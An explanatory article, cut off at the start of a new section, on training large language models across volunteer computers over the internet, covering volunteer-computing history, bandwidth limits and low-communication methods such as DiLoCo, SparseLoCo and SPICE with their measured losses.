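# Volunteer training of language models over the internet, and why commercial laboratories do not pursue it

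## What volunteer training is and why language models make it hard

Volunteer training means training one AI model on computers that many independent people and organisations contribute over ordinary internet connections. The model is usually a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. The companies behind the best-known models train them in data centres, on many thousands of identical chips joined by purpose-built links. A volunteer run would do the same work on graphics cards in homes, universities and small firms. Some projects pay their participants.

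Volunteer training grew out of volunteer computing, in which members of the public lend idle computers to a scientific project. Volunteer computing has worked for thirty years on certain kinds of problems.

### Volunteer computing

George Woltman founded the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search in 1996 to find Mersenne primes, which are prime numbers of the form 2^p − 1. A participant's computer fetches a value of p from a central server, tests offline whether 2^p − 1 is prime whenever the machine is idle, and reports the result. According to *On the Discovery of the 38th Known Mersenne Prime* (Woltman, 1999), the home computer of Nayan Hajratwala, one of 12,000 participants, needed 111 days of part-time work to prove a single number prime. It would have needed about three weeks running non-stop.

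The test starts with 4, squares it, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after division by 2^p − 1. It repeats these steps on each new remainder, p − 2 times in all, and 2^p − 1 is prime exactly when the last remainder is zero. Hajratwala's number required nearly seven million rounds. Each round needed the result of the one before, but the computer could run them all without communicating with any other machine until the end. To double-check the result, a second machine repeated the test, and the server compared only the last 64 bits. GIMPS lists 18 primes found so far, the latest in October 2024.

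SETI@home, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 1999, searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. The project cut its recordings into pieces of roughly half a megabyte, each covering 107 seconds of a narrow frequency band (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, *SETI@home*, 2025). On a Windows computer without a suitable graphics card, the median piece took well over two hours to analyse. A volunteer's machine could therefore stay busy on an average download of about 500 bits per second, a hundredth of what a dial-up modem could carry. At its peak the project had around a million active participants.

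Folding@home, which began in 2000 and simulates how proteins move, started with a harder problem. A protein simulation is naturally one long chain of steps, because each atom's position depends on where it was a moment earlier. Larson, Snow and colleagues (2009), in *Folding@Home and Genome@Home*, wrote that simulating even the fastest-folding protein would take decades on the fastest processor of the day, and that the difficulty was dividing such a calculation among many PCs on slow networks. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers solved this with algorithms that replace the long simulation with many short, completely independent ones. A volunteer's machine contacts the server only at the start and end of each piece of work, which takes from tens of minutes to a few days.

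Volunteer computing was cheap for the scientists. In *BOINC*, a paper on the software that most such projects share, Anderson (2019) put the cost of running a typical project at about $100,000 a year, for a sustained petaFLOP per second (10^15 arithmetic operations every second). Renting the same capacity from Amazon would have cost $42 million. The volunteers paid for the hardware and the electricity. Anderson noted that volunteer computing suits large collections of separate jobs when it doesn't matter how long any one job takes. Training a large language model needs a lot of memory and a lot of network traffic for each unit of computing, and Anderson considered volunteer computing a poor fit for work that needs either.

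### One step of training

Training starts from random weights and repeats the same step, often hundreds of thousands of times. Each step uses a fresh batch of text, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In notes on Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, the blogger desh2608 (2025) writes that batches for modern models usually contain 4 to 60 million tokens, and divides the step into three parts.

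In the forward pass, the model reads the batch and predicts each next token. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives a single number, the loss, which is higher the worse the predictions were. In the backward pass, the computer works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly. The full list of these answers is the gradient. It contains one number for every weight, so the gradient of a model with 671 billion weights is a list of 671 billion numbers. Last comes the optimiser step, which moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form:

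new weight = old weight − (step size × that weight's entry in the gradient)

Practical optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, but the principle is the same.

A gradient describes the slope of the loss at one exact setting of the weights, so once the weights have changed, the next step needs a new gradient. Training is therefore a chain in which each step depends on the one before, like the Mersenne test. The number that Hajratwala's computer repeatedly squared fitted into less than a megabyte, and one home computer could finish the whole chain in weeks, so thousands of volunteers could each take a chain of their own. But a large language model does not fit on a home computer, and a single device would need years to train even a much smaller one, so the participants have to share every step of the same chain.

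Some machine learning problems can be split into independent jobs, as in older volunteer computing projects. In *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) count MLC@Home among only a few successful uses of volunteer computing for machine learning up to that time. Its volunteers trained many small, separate models and never had to communicate with one another. Folding@home also found a way to divide its work into unrelated small jobs, but nobody has done the same for training one large model.

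### Two ways to share a step

Data parallelism divides the text. Every node (one participating unit of hardware, anything from a single graphics card to a server with eight data-centre chips) holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. If N nodes take equal parts and compute gradients g₁ to g_N, they then average them:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

The loss on the whole batch is the average of the losses on its parts, so g is exactly the gradient that a single computer would have computed from the whole batch. Every node applies the same update, and all of them begin the next step with identical weights. In the university lecture *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters*, Narayanan says this exchange happens at the end of every iteration.

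Standard training has all the machines exchange gradients at every step so that their copies of the model stay identical. If they skipped the exchange, each machine would update its copy using only its own share of the text, and the copies would drift apart. At the next step, the machines would compute gradients at different parameter values, and the average would no longer be the gradient of any one model. The standard method allows no drift, but how much training can tolerate is a question for experiment.

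The usual way to compute the average is a ring all-reduce. The nodes form a ring and cut the gradient into N chunks, where N is the number of nodes. Each node passes a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on, until every chunk includes a contribution from every node. The finished chunks then travel round the ring again so that every node has all of them. Each node sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, which is about twice its size when N is large. A new volunteer was pure gain in SETI@home, but here a new volunteer takes over some of the arithmetic without reducing the amount of data each of the other nodes must send and receive.

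Pipeline parallelism divides a language model's layers among the nodes, so that each node holds only a few of them and none needs room for the whole model. The layers process the text one after another. The first node runs its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the second, which continues from there. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Splitting the batch into small portions, called microbatches, keeps all the nodes busy at once. However, the nodes must exchange data during each training step as well as at the end of it. If a microbatch is a passage of 4,096 tokens and the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, a node must send 268 megabits to the next one, which takes about four and a half seconds on a home uplink of 60 megabits per second. Every microbatch requires a transfer of this size at every boundary between nodes,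 in both directions.

Large data-centre runs combine the two methods with several others, including one that splits the arithmetic inside a single layer. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Pluralis Research on training over the internet, explains that engineers match each method to the network, so that the one needing the most communication runs over the fastest links.

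### Five thousand years

Those links are much slower over the internet than inside a data centre. Avraham and colleagues give speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server, and tens of gigabytes per second between servers in the same data centre. Over the internet they assume hundreds of megabits per second, and a megabit is an eighth of a megabyte. Delay also grows, from a few microseconds to tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

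*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The calculation assumes the model is trained by plain data parallelism between homes with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. Dividing one by the other gives about 235,000 updates. At each update a node must move a gradient of 671 billion numbers, at 32 bits per number, once out and once back:

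2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits, or 5.4 terabytes

At 60 million bits per second, that takes about 716,000 seconds, or a little over eight days. Repeating it 235,000 times would take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000.

The same 5.4 terabytes would take the following times over other links, with round speeds chosen from the ranges that Avraham and colleagues give:

| Link | Speed | Time to move one update |
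|---|---|---|
| Inside a server | 300 gigabytes per second | 18 seconds |
| Between servers in a data centre | 30 gigabytes per second | 3 minutes |
| Good internet connection | 300 megabits per second | 40 hours |
| Epoch AI's home uplink | 60 megabits per second | 8.3 days |

Real data centres take much less than three minutes, because they spread the model over many servers and each link carries only part of the gradient.

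The 5,000 years are all time spent waiting for data. The calculation leaves out the computing itself and assumes that every participant has a machine that can hold all 671 billion weights, which no home computer can. Both simplifications make volunteer training look faster than it would be. However, the calculation also makes it look slower by assuming a procedure that nobody proposes to use. The total time is the number of exchanges, times the count of numbers sent in each, times the bits per number, divided by the speed of the link. Reducing any of the first three by a factor of a hundred reduces the total by the same factor. Low-communication training methods reduce one or more of these three factors without spoiling the model, so machines exchange far less data than in the standard procedure.

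Shrinking the model is the least attractive option. Epoch AI calculates that if each exchange could take ten minutes, the same home connection would support a model of only about 600 million parameters. Even then, 235,000 exchanges would take four and a half years.

### Machines that leave, lag or lie

Three difficulties would remain even with faster connections. Volunteer computing projects dealt with all three long ago, but their solutions depended on the jobs being independent.

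Nodes join, leave and fail during a run, which engineers call churn. When a participant in the prime search disappeared, the server gave the number to somebody else, and the project lost one test's worth of time. In standard training, however, no step can finish until every node has delivered its share. According to Avraham and colleagues, if ordinary data-centre software loses a node in the middle of an exchange, the other nodes wait until a time limit expires, and then the whole job aborts and has to restart from its last saved copy. This is tolerable in data centres because failures are fairly rare and replacements are ready. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. In an open pool of home machines, a node can leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

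Volunteers' hardware also varies. Woltman's server gave slow computers the lighter task of looking for small factors, and the SETI@home team wrote dozens of versions of its program to suit different processors and graphics cards. Machines that work in lockstep can go only as fast as the slowest one. Diskin and colleagues found that, even in systems designed to let machines come and go, a single participant with a poor connection cuts training speed by orders of magnitude. A graphics card with too little memory for its share of the model cannot take part at all.

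A volunteer project also can't assume that the results it receives are correct. SETI@home received wrong results from overheated processors, faulty software, and people who had hacked the program to collect credit for work they had not done. It therefore sent every job to two computers and accepted the answer only if both agreed. At first this duplication took up half of the project's computing power. Korpela and colleagues report that exempting machines with a good record, apart from random checks, reduced that share to a few per cent.

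Training can also repeat work to check it, but errors must be caught much sooner. A false SETI@home result affected the data for only one small piece of the sky, and the team could recheck it at any time. A false gradient enters the average within the same step and alters every copy of the model, so all later training builds on the error. The organisers must catch it before the merge or return to an earlier copy and discard the work done since. Checking is harder because even honest machines give slightly different answers to the same calculation if their processors differ. SETI@home allowed for this with tolerances, up to 1 per cent for the strength of a signal.

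Epoch AI considers bandwidth a more serious obstacle than unreliable hardware or trust, and expects that neither of those will prevent training at scale in the end. It points to systems that already cope with mixed and intermittently available machines. It cites nothing comparable for dishonest participants, so its optimism about trust has less support.

### Four arrangements under one name

People use the word "decentralised" for at least four ways of organising a training run. In the first, unpaid volunteers lend their machines, as they did for SETI@home. In the second, an open network admits anyone who meets its technical requirements and pays them, often in its own cryptocurrency. In the third, an organiser invites selected partners, typically firms or universities with proper servers. In the fourth, a large company trains one model across several of its own data centres, which is not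 volunteer training because no independent party contributes.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy discussions often conflate distributed and decentralised training. They propose to call training "distributed" when a central entity coordinates several distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community provides the computing power without such an entity. They point out that both draw on the same technical advances but differ in their motives and their consequences for regulation. The distinction is useful but too coarse for judging evidence, because paid strangers and invited partners both count as a community and pose very different problems.

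Anderson's *BOINC*, an earlier paper from 2004 on the same software, compared public volunteers with "grids", the pools of computers that universities and companies shared among themselves. Professionals managed the grid machines, kept them switched on and connected them by fast links, and an employer could fire anyone who falsified results. A volunteer project had no control over its participants, so it needed duplicate computing and cheat-resistant accounting that a grid could do without.

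A company that trains a model across two of its own sites shows that the method works over a distance. But its chips are uniform, its links are private fibre and its staff can replace whatever breaks, so the run does not test whether the method can withstand churn or sabotage, or whether any volunteers would join. A run among invited partners may use the public internet, but the organiser knows the partners and can contact them when a server malfunctions. If they use data-centre chips, the run also provides little evidence about home graphics cards.

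An open network that pays its participants relies on strangers and gives them a reason to cheat. Some SETI@home volunteers faked results just for points on a public leaderboard, so payment can only increase the temptation. The size of a paid network also shows how much computing a given amount of money attracts, not how much people would donate. Unpaid projects do show how much people donate, but the results may not apply to commercial models. Korpela and colleagues list competition, community and support for the science among their volunteers' motives, and people who left their computers on overnight to look for extraterrestrials might not do the same for a model that a company intends to sell.

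Results about bandwidth transfer between volunteer and commercial training better than other results do, though mostly from volunteer to commercial. A training method that works over a home connection will also work over a company's private fibre, but the reverse may not hold.

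## Experiments on sending updates less often and in compressed form

The 5,000 years of waiting in Epoch AI's calculation depend on how many exchanges there are, how many numbers are sent in each one, and how many bits each number takes. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to reduce all three and have measured how much worse the trained model gets. Most of their methods build on DiLoCo (short for "Distributed Low-Communication" training), which a team at Google DeepMind published in November 2023.

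### DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges. Every node holds a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps before it contacts the others. One round goes like this:

1. All nodes start from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each node trains its copy for H inner steps on its own share of the text. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, and communicates with nobody.
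3. Each node i subtracts its new weights from the shared ones: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This difference is its pseudo-gradient, which it sends in place of a gradient.
4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_N) / N.
5. In the outer step, every node applies the same update to the shared weights, and the next round begins from there.

If the outer step only subtracted Δ from θ, the new shared model would be the plain average of the nodes' models. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which also keeps a running sum m of earlier pseudo-gradients:

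m ← 0.9 × m + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × m)

A weight that the nodes push in the same direction round after round therefore moves further than it would with averaging alone. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried several outer optimisers in *DiLoCo*, and plain averaging did clearly worse than this one.

The main DiLoCo experiment used eight nodes and a model with 150 million parameters. The researchers first trained the model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps on C4, a public collection of web text, and then ran DiLoCo for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps, or 64,000 steps per node. In this second phase, each node processed 512 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, for a total of about 34 billion tokens. The table compares the result with other ways of running those 64,000 steps. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The times exclude communication.

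| Second phase of training | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight nodes, exchange at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight nodes, DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One node, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo outperformed standard data parallelism while communicating 500 times less often. But the standard run was a fairly weak baseline, because it used its extra compute for a batch eight times larger and made no more updates than a single node. The run in the last row used the same compute to make more updates, one after another, and outperformed DiLoCo. Douillard and colleagues list this loss of efficiency among the method's limitations.

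The researchers also varied the number of inner steps from 50 to 2,000. Exchanging updates more often than every 500 steps brought little benefit, and at 1,000 steps perplexity was only 2.9 per cent higher than at 50. Results differed little between nodes training on similar text and nodes training on different kinds of text, which is convenient if volunteers supply their own data.

Each exchange is still as large as in standard training. With 500 inner steps between exchanges, Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years would fall to ten, which is too long, so the exchanges also have to be smaller.

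### Sending the model in parts

DiLoCo leaves the connection idle for hundreds of steps and then sends everything at once while the processors wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments of three layers each. The nodes still merge their copies of each fragment after a fixed number of inner steps, but at a different time for each fragment, so they send only a small part of the model at once. In a model with 24 layers, this cuts the peak load on the connection by a factor of eight.

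The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit. The merged version is slightly out of date when it arrives, and each node blends it with its current weights. In a test with a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten inner steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent.

The third change is quantisation, which means sending each number with fewer bits. Streaming DiLoCo uses four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so every value rounds to plus or minus a power of two. Each node adds up what it receives in full 32-bit precision, and the team found no loss of quality from the rounding.

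The largest comparison of Streaming DiLoCo with standard data-parallel training used two nodes, a model with 1 billion parameters, 100 inner steps and up to 250 billion tokens. Both methods ended with a loss of 2.45. The standard run exchanged 4,418 terabytes and the streaming run 11, which is 400 times less. By the paper's estimate, the standard run would take 1,097 hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second, and the streaming run 8.75 hours, including 6.75 hours of computing. The losses come from real training, but the paper's figures for processor utilization at a given connection speed come from a simulator. Two nodes is also the easiest case, since the loss tends to rise as nodes are added.

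### SparseLoCo and error feedback

Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers in an update. The Streaming DiLoCo team tried it by setting part of each pseudo-gradient to zero and discarding the original values. The model was clearly worse than with 4-bit rounding, even when they kept the largest values. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes SparseLoCo, in which each node instead saves the values it doesn't send and adds them to its next update, a technique called error feedback.

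After its inner steps, each node has a pseudo-gradient Δ as in DiLoCo. It also has a buffer e, which holds everything it has not yet sent. The round then continues:

e ← 0.95 × e + Δ

s = Q(Top-k(e))

e ← e − s

θ ← θ − α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

The node first reduces the buffer's old contents by 5 per cent and adds the new pseudo-gradient. Top-k selects the k entries with the largest absolute values in each block of 4,096, and Q rounds each of them to 2 bits. The node sends the result, s, and subtracts it from the buffer. All nodes then average what they have received and update the shared weights with an outer step size α.

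Suppose a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.1 in every round, too small to be selected. Its entry in the buffer grows from 0.1 to 0.195 to 0.285 and would eventually approach 2, twenty times the original value. Long before then, the entry will probably be among the largest in its block, and the node will send the accumulated change all at once. Changes that keep reversing direction cancel out in the buffer.

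If a node keeps 64 of the 4,096 values in a block, it needs 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, because 2¹² = 4,096:

32-bit update: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

SparseLoCo update: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

The ratio is about 146. The messages in the paper are even smaller. Their reported sizes work out to about 8.6 bits per transmitted value when a node keeps 128 values per block, which implies a more compact encoding of the positions.

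The main comparison used eight nodes to train a model with 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. It included DeMo ("decoupled momentum"), a method from the company Nous Research that also relies on error feedback. In ordinary data parallelism, every node has the same running averages of past gradients, but in DeMo each node keeps its own. At every step, each node breaks its average down into frequency components, much as image compression does, then sends the strongest ones and subtracts them from the average. The weaker components remain in the average and accumulate. This makes the messages much smaller but does not reduce how often nodes exchange them. The total in the table is the size of one update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

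| Method | Share of values sent | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 inner steps | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 inner steps | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 inner steps | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

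SparseLoCo with 3.12 per cent of the values nearly matched standard training and beat DiLoCo while sending a thirtieth as much data as DiLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that the error-feedback buffer serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's outer momentum, since both accumulate past changes. Two of their tests support this. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87 without outer momentum, but stayed at 2.76 when each node kept a separate momentum buffer and regularly removed its largest entries. Adding Top-k to DiLoCo while keeping the outer momentum gave poor results. Selecting values at random was much worse than selecting the largest, with a loss of 2.98 at the same 3.12 per cent.

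Combining the 146-fold compression with less frequent exchanges raises the loss. With 50 inner steps and eight nodes, keeping 64 values per block gave a loss of 2.89, against 2.81 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for standard training. SparseLoCo's best loss, 2.78, came from keeping 512 values per block, which by the same arithmetic compresses the update only 18-fold.

There is a further catch in how the messages travel. A ring all-reduce keeps each node's traffic nearly constant because the nodes add their values together on the way, but sparse updates from different nodes mostly cover different positions. The simplest implementation therefore passes every node's message to every other node, and traffic grows with the number of nodes. Per weight, the two methods send

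32-bit all-reduce: 2(N − 1)/N × 32 bits

SparseLoCo: (N − 1) × 896/4,096 bits

Dividing the first by the second gives a saving of about 293/N. The saving is 37-fold with eight nodes and less than fivefold with 64, and it disappears at about 293 nodes. Sarfi and colleagues note that nodes could merge overlapping positions along the way, or send their updates to a central server. A server would suit home connections, which usually upload more slowly than they download, because each node would upload its compressed message only once.

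### Averaging a few weights at a time

The methods described so far send changes to the weights. SPARTA, which Mohamed Baioumy and Alex Cheema of the company Exo Labs presented in early 2025, sends some of the weights themselves. The nodes train separately, but they frequently pick a small random subset of the weights and average those across all nodes. If they picked 1 per cent each time, any given weight would be averaged about once in a hundred exchanges. The copies never become identical, but the averaging keeps each weight from drifting far from its average across the nodes.

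Pluralis Research uses an asynchronous form, in which nodes exchange a small, fixed share of the slower-changing weights in the background and never stop to wait for the result. Avraham and colleagues used it to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters over the internet, and the model came close to a centrally trained reference model. However, they also split the model between machines and compressed what the machines passed to each other, so the run doesn't show how much this kind of averaging alone reduces the model's quality.

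### Exchanging with selected partners

In all these methods, information from every node reaches every other node in each round of communication. Gossip methods instead have each node exchange data with a few partners and pick new ones in the next round. Information spreads through the network over time, and a single slow link does not delay every node.

Gossip makes compression harder, because the nodes no longer start from the same weights. Suppose one node has just lowered a weight from 0.52 to 0.50, while its partner has the same weight at 0.40. If the first node sends the change, −0.02, the partner moves to 0.38, which is further from 0.50. If it sends the value, 0.50, the partner can move to the average, 0.45. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has nodes send values. Each node uses an error-feedback buffer to select the 128 weights in every 4,096 with the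 largest accumulated changes, and sends their current values, corrected for what the buffer held back. For each weight, the receiver averages its own value with those its partners sent, then takes an outer step with momentum.

Cagnasso and colleagues trained a model with 134 million parameters on 2.7 billion tokens. Standard training reached a loss of 3.17. SPICE, with each node contacting half of the others, reached 3.19 with 8 nodes, 3.20 with 32 and 3.23 with 128. Over the same range, the loss of an uncompressed gossip method with two partners per node rose from 3.19 to 3.37. For a model with 551 million parameters trained on 11 billion tokens, SPICE reached 2.70 with 32 nodes, against 2.63 for standard training. They also used eight nodes to train a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, with 7 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens. SPICE reached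 a loss of 2.368, against 2.362 for standard training.

The result with 128 nodes is less promising for volunteers than it looks, because each node sends about as many values as it would in an ordinary ring all-reduce. After every step, it sends one thirty-second of its weights to each of 64 partners, which adds up to two full copies of the model. SPICE saves a lot of traffic with eight nodes, where each sends only an eighth of a copy per step, but under this rule the saving disappears as the network grows. The remaining advantage is that the nodes don't all have to complete a single exchange together.

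### How quality falls as nodes are added

Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight in DiLoCo is like dividing training compute by 1.5, and that a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as centralised training. It bases this on the most thorough study of the question, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on C4, using one, two, four or eight nodes, 30 inner steps and about 20 tokens per parameter. They divided each total batch evenly among the nodes, and tuned its size and the learning rates separately for each setting. The best total batch size was larger with more nodes. The baseline was standard data parallelism on the same number of tokens.

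The study reports losses, so the cost in compute has to come from a conversion. Under standard training, the loss fell in proportion to P^−0.0953, where P is the number of parameters. Compute grows with P², because a model twice as large also gets twice as many tokens. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore changes with the 21st power of that loss (2 / 0.0953 ≈ 21), and a loss 1 per cent higher corresponds to about 23 per cent more compute. Applied to the eight-node results, this gives:

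| Parameters | Tokens | Standard training | DiLoCo, 8 nodes | Difference | Equivalent extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 1.8 billion | 3.167 | 3.265 | 3.1% | 1.9× |
| 335 million | 6.6 billion | 2.784 | 2.841 | 2.0% | 1.5× |
| 550 million | 11 billion | 2.653 | 2.698 | 1.7% | 1.4× |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2.460 | 2.493 | 1.3% | 1.3× |
| 2.4 billion | 48 billion | 2.326 | 2.351 | 1.1% | 1.25× |

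Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 is reasonable for a model of a few hundred million parameters but too high for the largest model in the table, because the penalty shrank with every increase in size. Standard training is a slightly weak baseline, since DiLoCo on a single node beat it by 0.4 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters through outer momentum alone. Relative to single-node DiLoCo, the penalty for eight nodes is a factor of about 1.35.

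There is less evidence for larger models, because Charles and colleagues trained those with 4 and 10 billion parameters on only one, two and four nodes. Two nodes did slightly better than standard training at both sizes. With four nodes, the loss was higher than in standard training by 0.26 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.18 per cent at 4 billion and 0.29 per cent at 10 billion, so the gap was tiny but had stopped shrinking. Curves fitted to the smaller models imply that four nodes should start to do better than standard training at around 4 billion parameters, but this did not happen. Poor tuning may explain this, since the two largest models used predicted settings.

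The sixfold figure assumes that every eightfold increase in nodes costs another factor of 1.5. Going from 1 to 10,000 takes 4.43 such increases, and 1.5^4.43 is 6.0. The study also offers a combined formula for the loss with P parameters and N nodes:

L ≈ 19.2 × P^−0.0985 × N^0.0116

This formula gives a factor of 1.6 at eight nodes and nearly nine at 10,000. But it applies the same percentage penalty to models of every size, although the table shows that the penalty varies with size. The team found that a formula in which the number of nodes interacts with model size predicted the held-out results better. The study also used at most eight nodes, so the figure for 10,000 is an extrapolation to 1,250 times that number.

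In later experiments with more than eight nodes, plain DiLoCo's loss rose faster than the 0.8 per cent per doubling of nodes that the formula predicts. In the 512-million-parameter tests by Sarfi and colleagues, with 50 inner steps, the loss went from 2.81 with 8 nodes to 2.87 with 16 and 2.93 with 32, or about 2 per cent per doubling. Standard training reached 2.69, so if the conversion above holds for their model, plain DiLoCo with 32 nodes needed about six times the compute. *LACCO* (2026), a paper on hiding the exchanges behind computation, reports a similar pattern for a model with 134 million parameters and 30 inner steps. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.941 with 2 nodes to 3.029 with 8 and 3.143 with 16, although the other settings were not retuned as nodes were added.

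These were small models, and the gap with standard training again seems to narrow as models grow. Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 16 nodes, also with 50 inner steps. DiLoCo's loss was 1.3 per cent above that of standard training (2.37 against 2.34), compared with 6.7 per cent at 512 million parameters. SparseLoCo's loss was 2.36. The larger model also trained for longer, which may account for part of the difference. On eight nodes, the smaller model trained for only about 2,445 steps, enough for about 49 merges at one every 50 steps.

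One reason for the decline is that each node gets a smaller share of a fixed batch as more nodes are added. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, tested up to 128 nodes on a model with 178 million parameters and a total batch of about 524,000 tokens. With 128 nodes, each node trains on only two passages of text per step, which makes its gradient noisy. Giving every node a full batch avoids this problem but wastes compute. The original DiLoCo experiments used full batches, and going from 8 nodes to 64 multiplied the compute by eight but lowered perplexity only from 15.08 to 14.95.

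Horoi and colleagues also blame interference, where the nodes' updates partly conflict when averaged. Their remedy, IsoLoCo, rescales the combined update for each weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. MuLoCo, which Benjamin Thérien and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a related idea during the inner steps by replacing AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the directions of each update. In tests by Horoi and colleagues, IsoLoCo consistently beat DiLoCo, and its lead grew with the number of nodes. With AdamW, IsoLoCo matched or surpassed MuLoCo when there were many nodes, and with Muon it had the lowest loss of all the methods at 32 or more nodes.

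Part of the penalty may come from poorly chosen settings. AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients, which covers fewer tokens when each node's batch shrinks. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) reports that lengthening the average to compensate improved both DiLoCo and IsoLoCo. Two other inner optimisers, SOAP and SPlus, kept the loss within 3 per cent with more than 50 nodes, on models of 178 and 512 million parameters. By the conversion above, that is less than a twofold loss of compute. Plain DiLoCo lost far more with 32 nodes.

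Researchers disagree about whether larger models also tolerate longer gaps between exchanges. Charles and colleagues found that they do, in tests with up to 300 inner steps between exchanges. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that 1,000 inner steps barely affected a model with 160 million parameters and noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The two results are compatible if the harm begins above 300 steps. The smallest model in the second paper also trained on a different and much smaller dataset, so model size may not be the cause.

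The experiments suggest that, with a well-chosen method, training across tens of nodes at most doubles the compute required, and that the increase is smaller for larger models. Nobody has run a controlled comparison with thousands of nodes, so Epoch AI's sixfold estimate could be too high or too low.

### From test hardware to home computers

Almost all of these comparisons ran on data-centre hardware. Charles and colleagues used Google's AI chips, and Horoi and colleagues used servers with four or eight Nvidia data-centre processors. Cagnasso and colleagues simulated their 128 nodes in software. They measured speed separately on eight graphics cards in a single machine, limiting the bandwidth artificially but adding no delay. At 1 gigabit per second, SPICE in the same time reached a loss 6 per cent lower than standard training, but that connection is about 17 times faster than Epoch AI's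 home uplink.

The losses should carry over to the internet as long as every node finishes its inner steps and delivers its update, because the arithmetic is the same wherever the nodes are. But in the main comparisons the nodes were equally fast, present in every round and honest. If some nodes took ten times as long as others, the run would have to wait for the slow nodes or continue without their updates, and these comparisons do not measure the effect of either. SparseLoCo has since been used to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, but Sarfi and colleagues say that a matching centralised run would have been too expensive, so there is no measure of the quality lost.

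The evidence on training speed over slow links also comes largely from simulation. Charles and colleagues calculated the bandwidth each node would need in order to spend at least half of its time computing. For a model with 10 billion parameters, this was 105 gigabits per second with standard training and 0.5 with DiLoCo at 300 inner steps. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, it was 324 and 1.7. A home uplink of 0.06 gigabits per second is well below both DiLoCo figures, although adding SparseLoCo's compression could make up the difference. The calculation assumes that each node computes at data-centre speed. A node ten times slower could meet the same target with a tenth of the bandwidth, because it would have ten times as long to send each update.

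Memory is a harder limit for home machines. Each node in DiLoCo stores the whole model, two running averages for AdamW, the shared weights from the last merge and the outer momentum. That makes five numbers per weight, or 20 bytes at 32-bit precision, while standard training needs three. A model with 1 billion parameters takes 20 gigabytes before it processes any text, which nearly fills a high-end home graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Streaming DiLoCo can keep the shared weights and outer momentum in the computer's ordinary memory until they are needed, which reduces the requirement on the card to about 12 bytes per weight. A model with 10 billion parameters would still need 120 gigabytes on every participant's card.

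## Experiments on splitting one model across many machines

Home graphics cards cannot be used for data parallelism once a model exceeds their memory, no matter how many volunteers take part. At 12 bytes per parameter, a card with 24 gigabytes can train a model of at most 2 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because activations also use memory.

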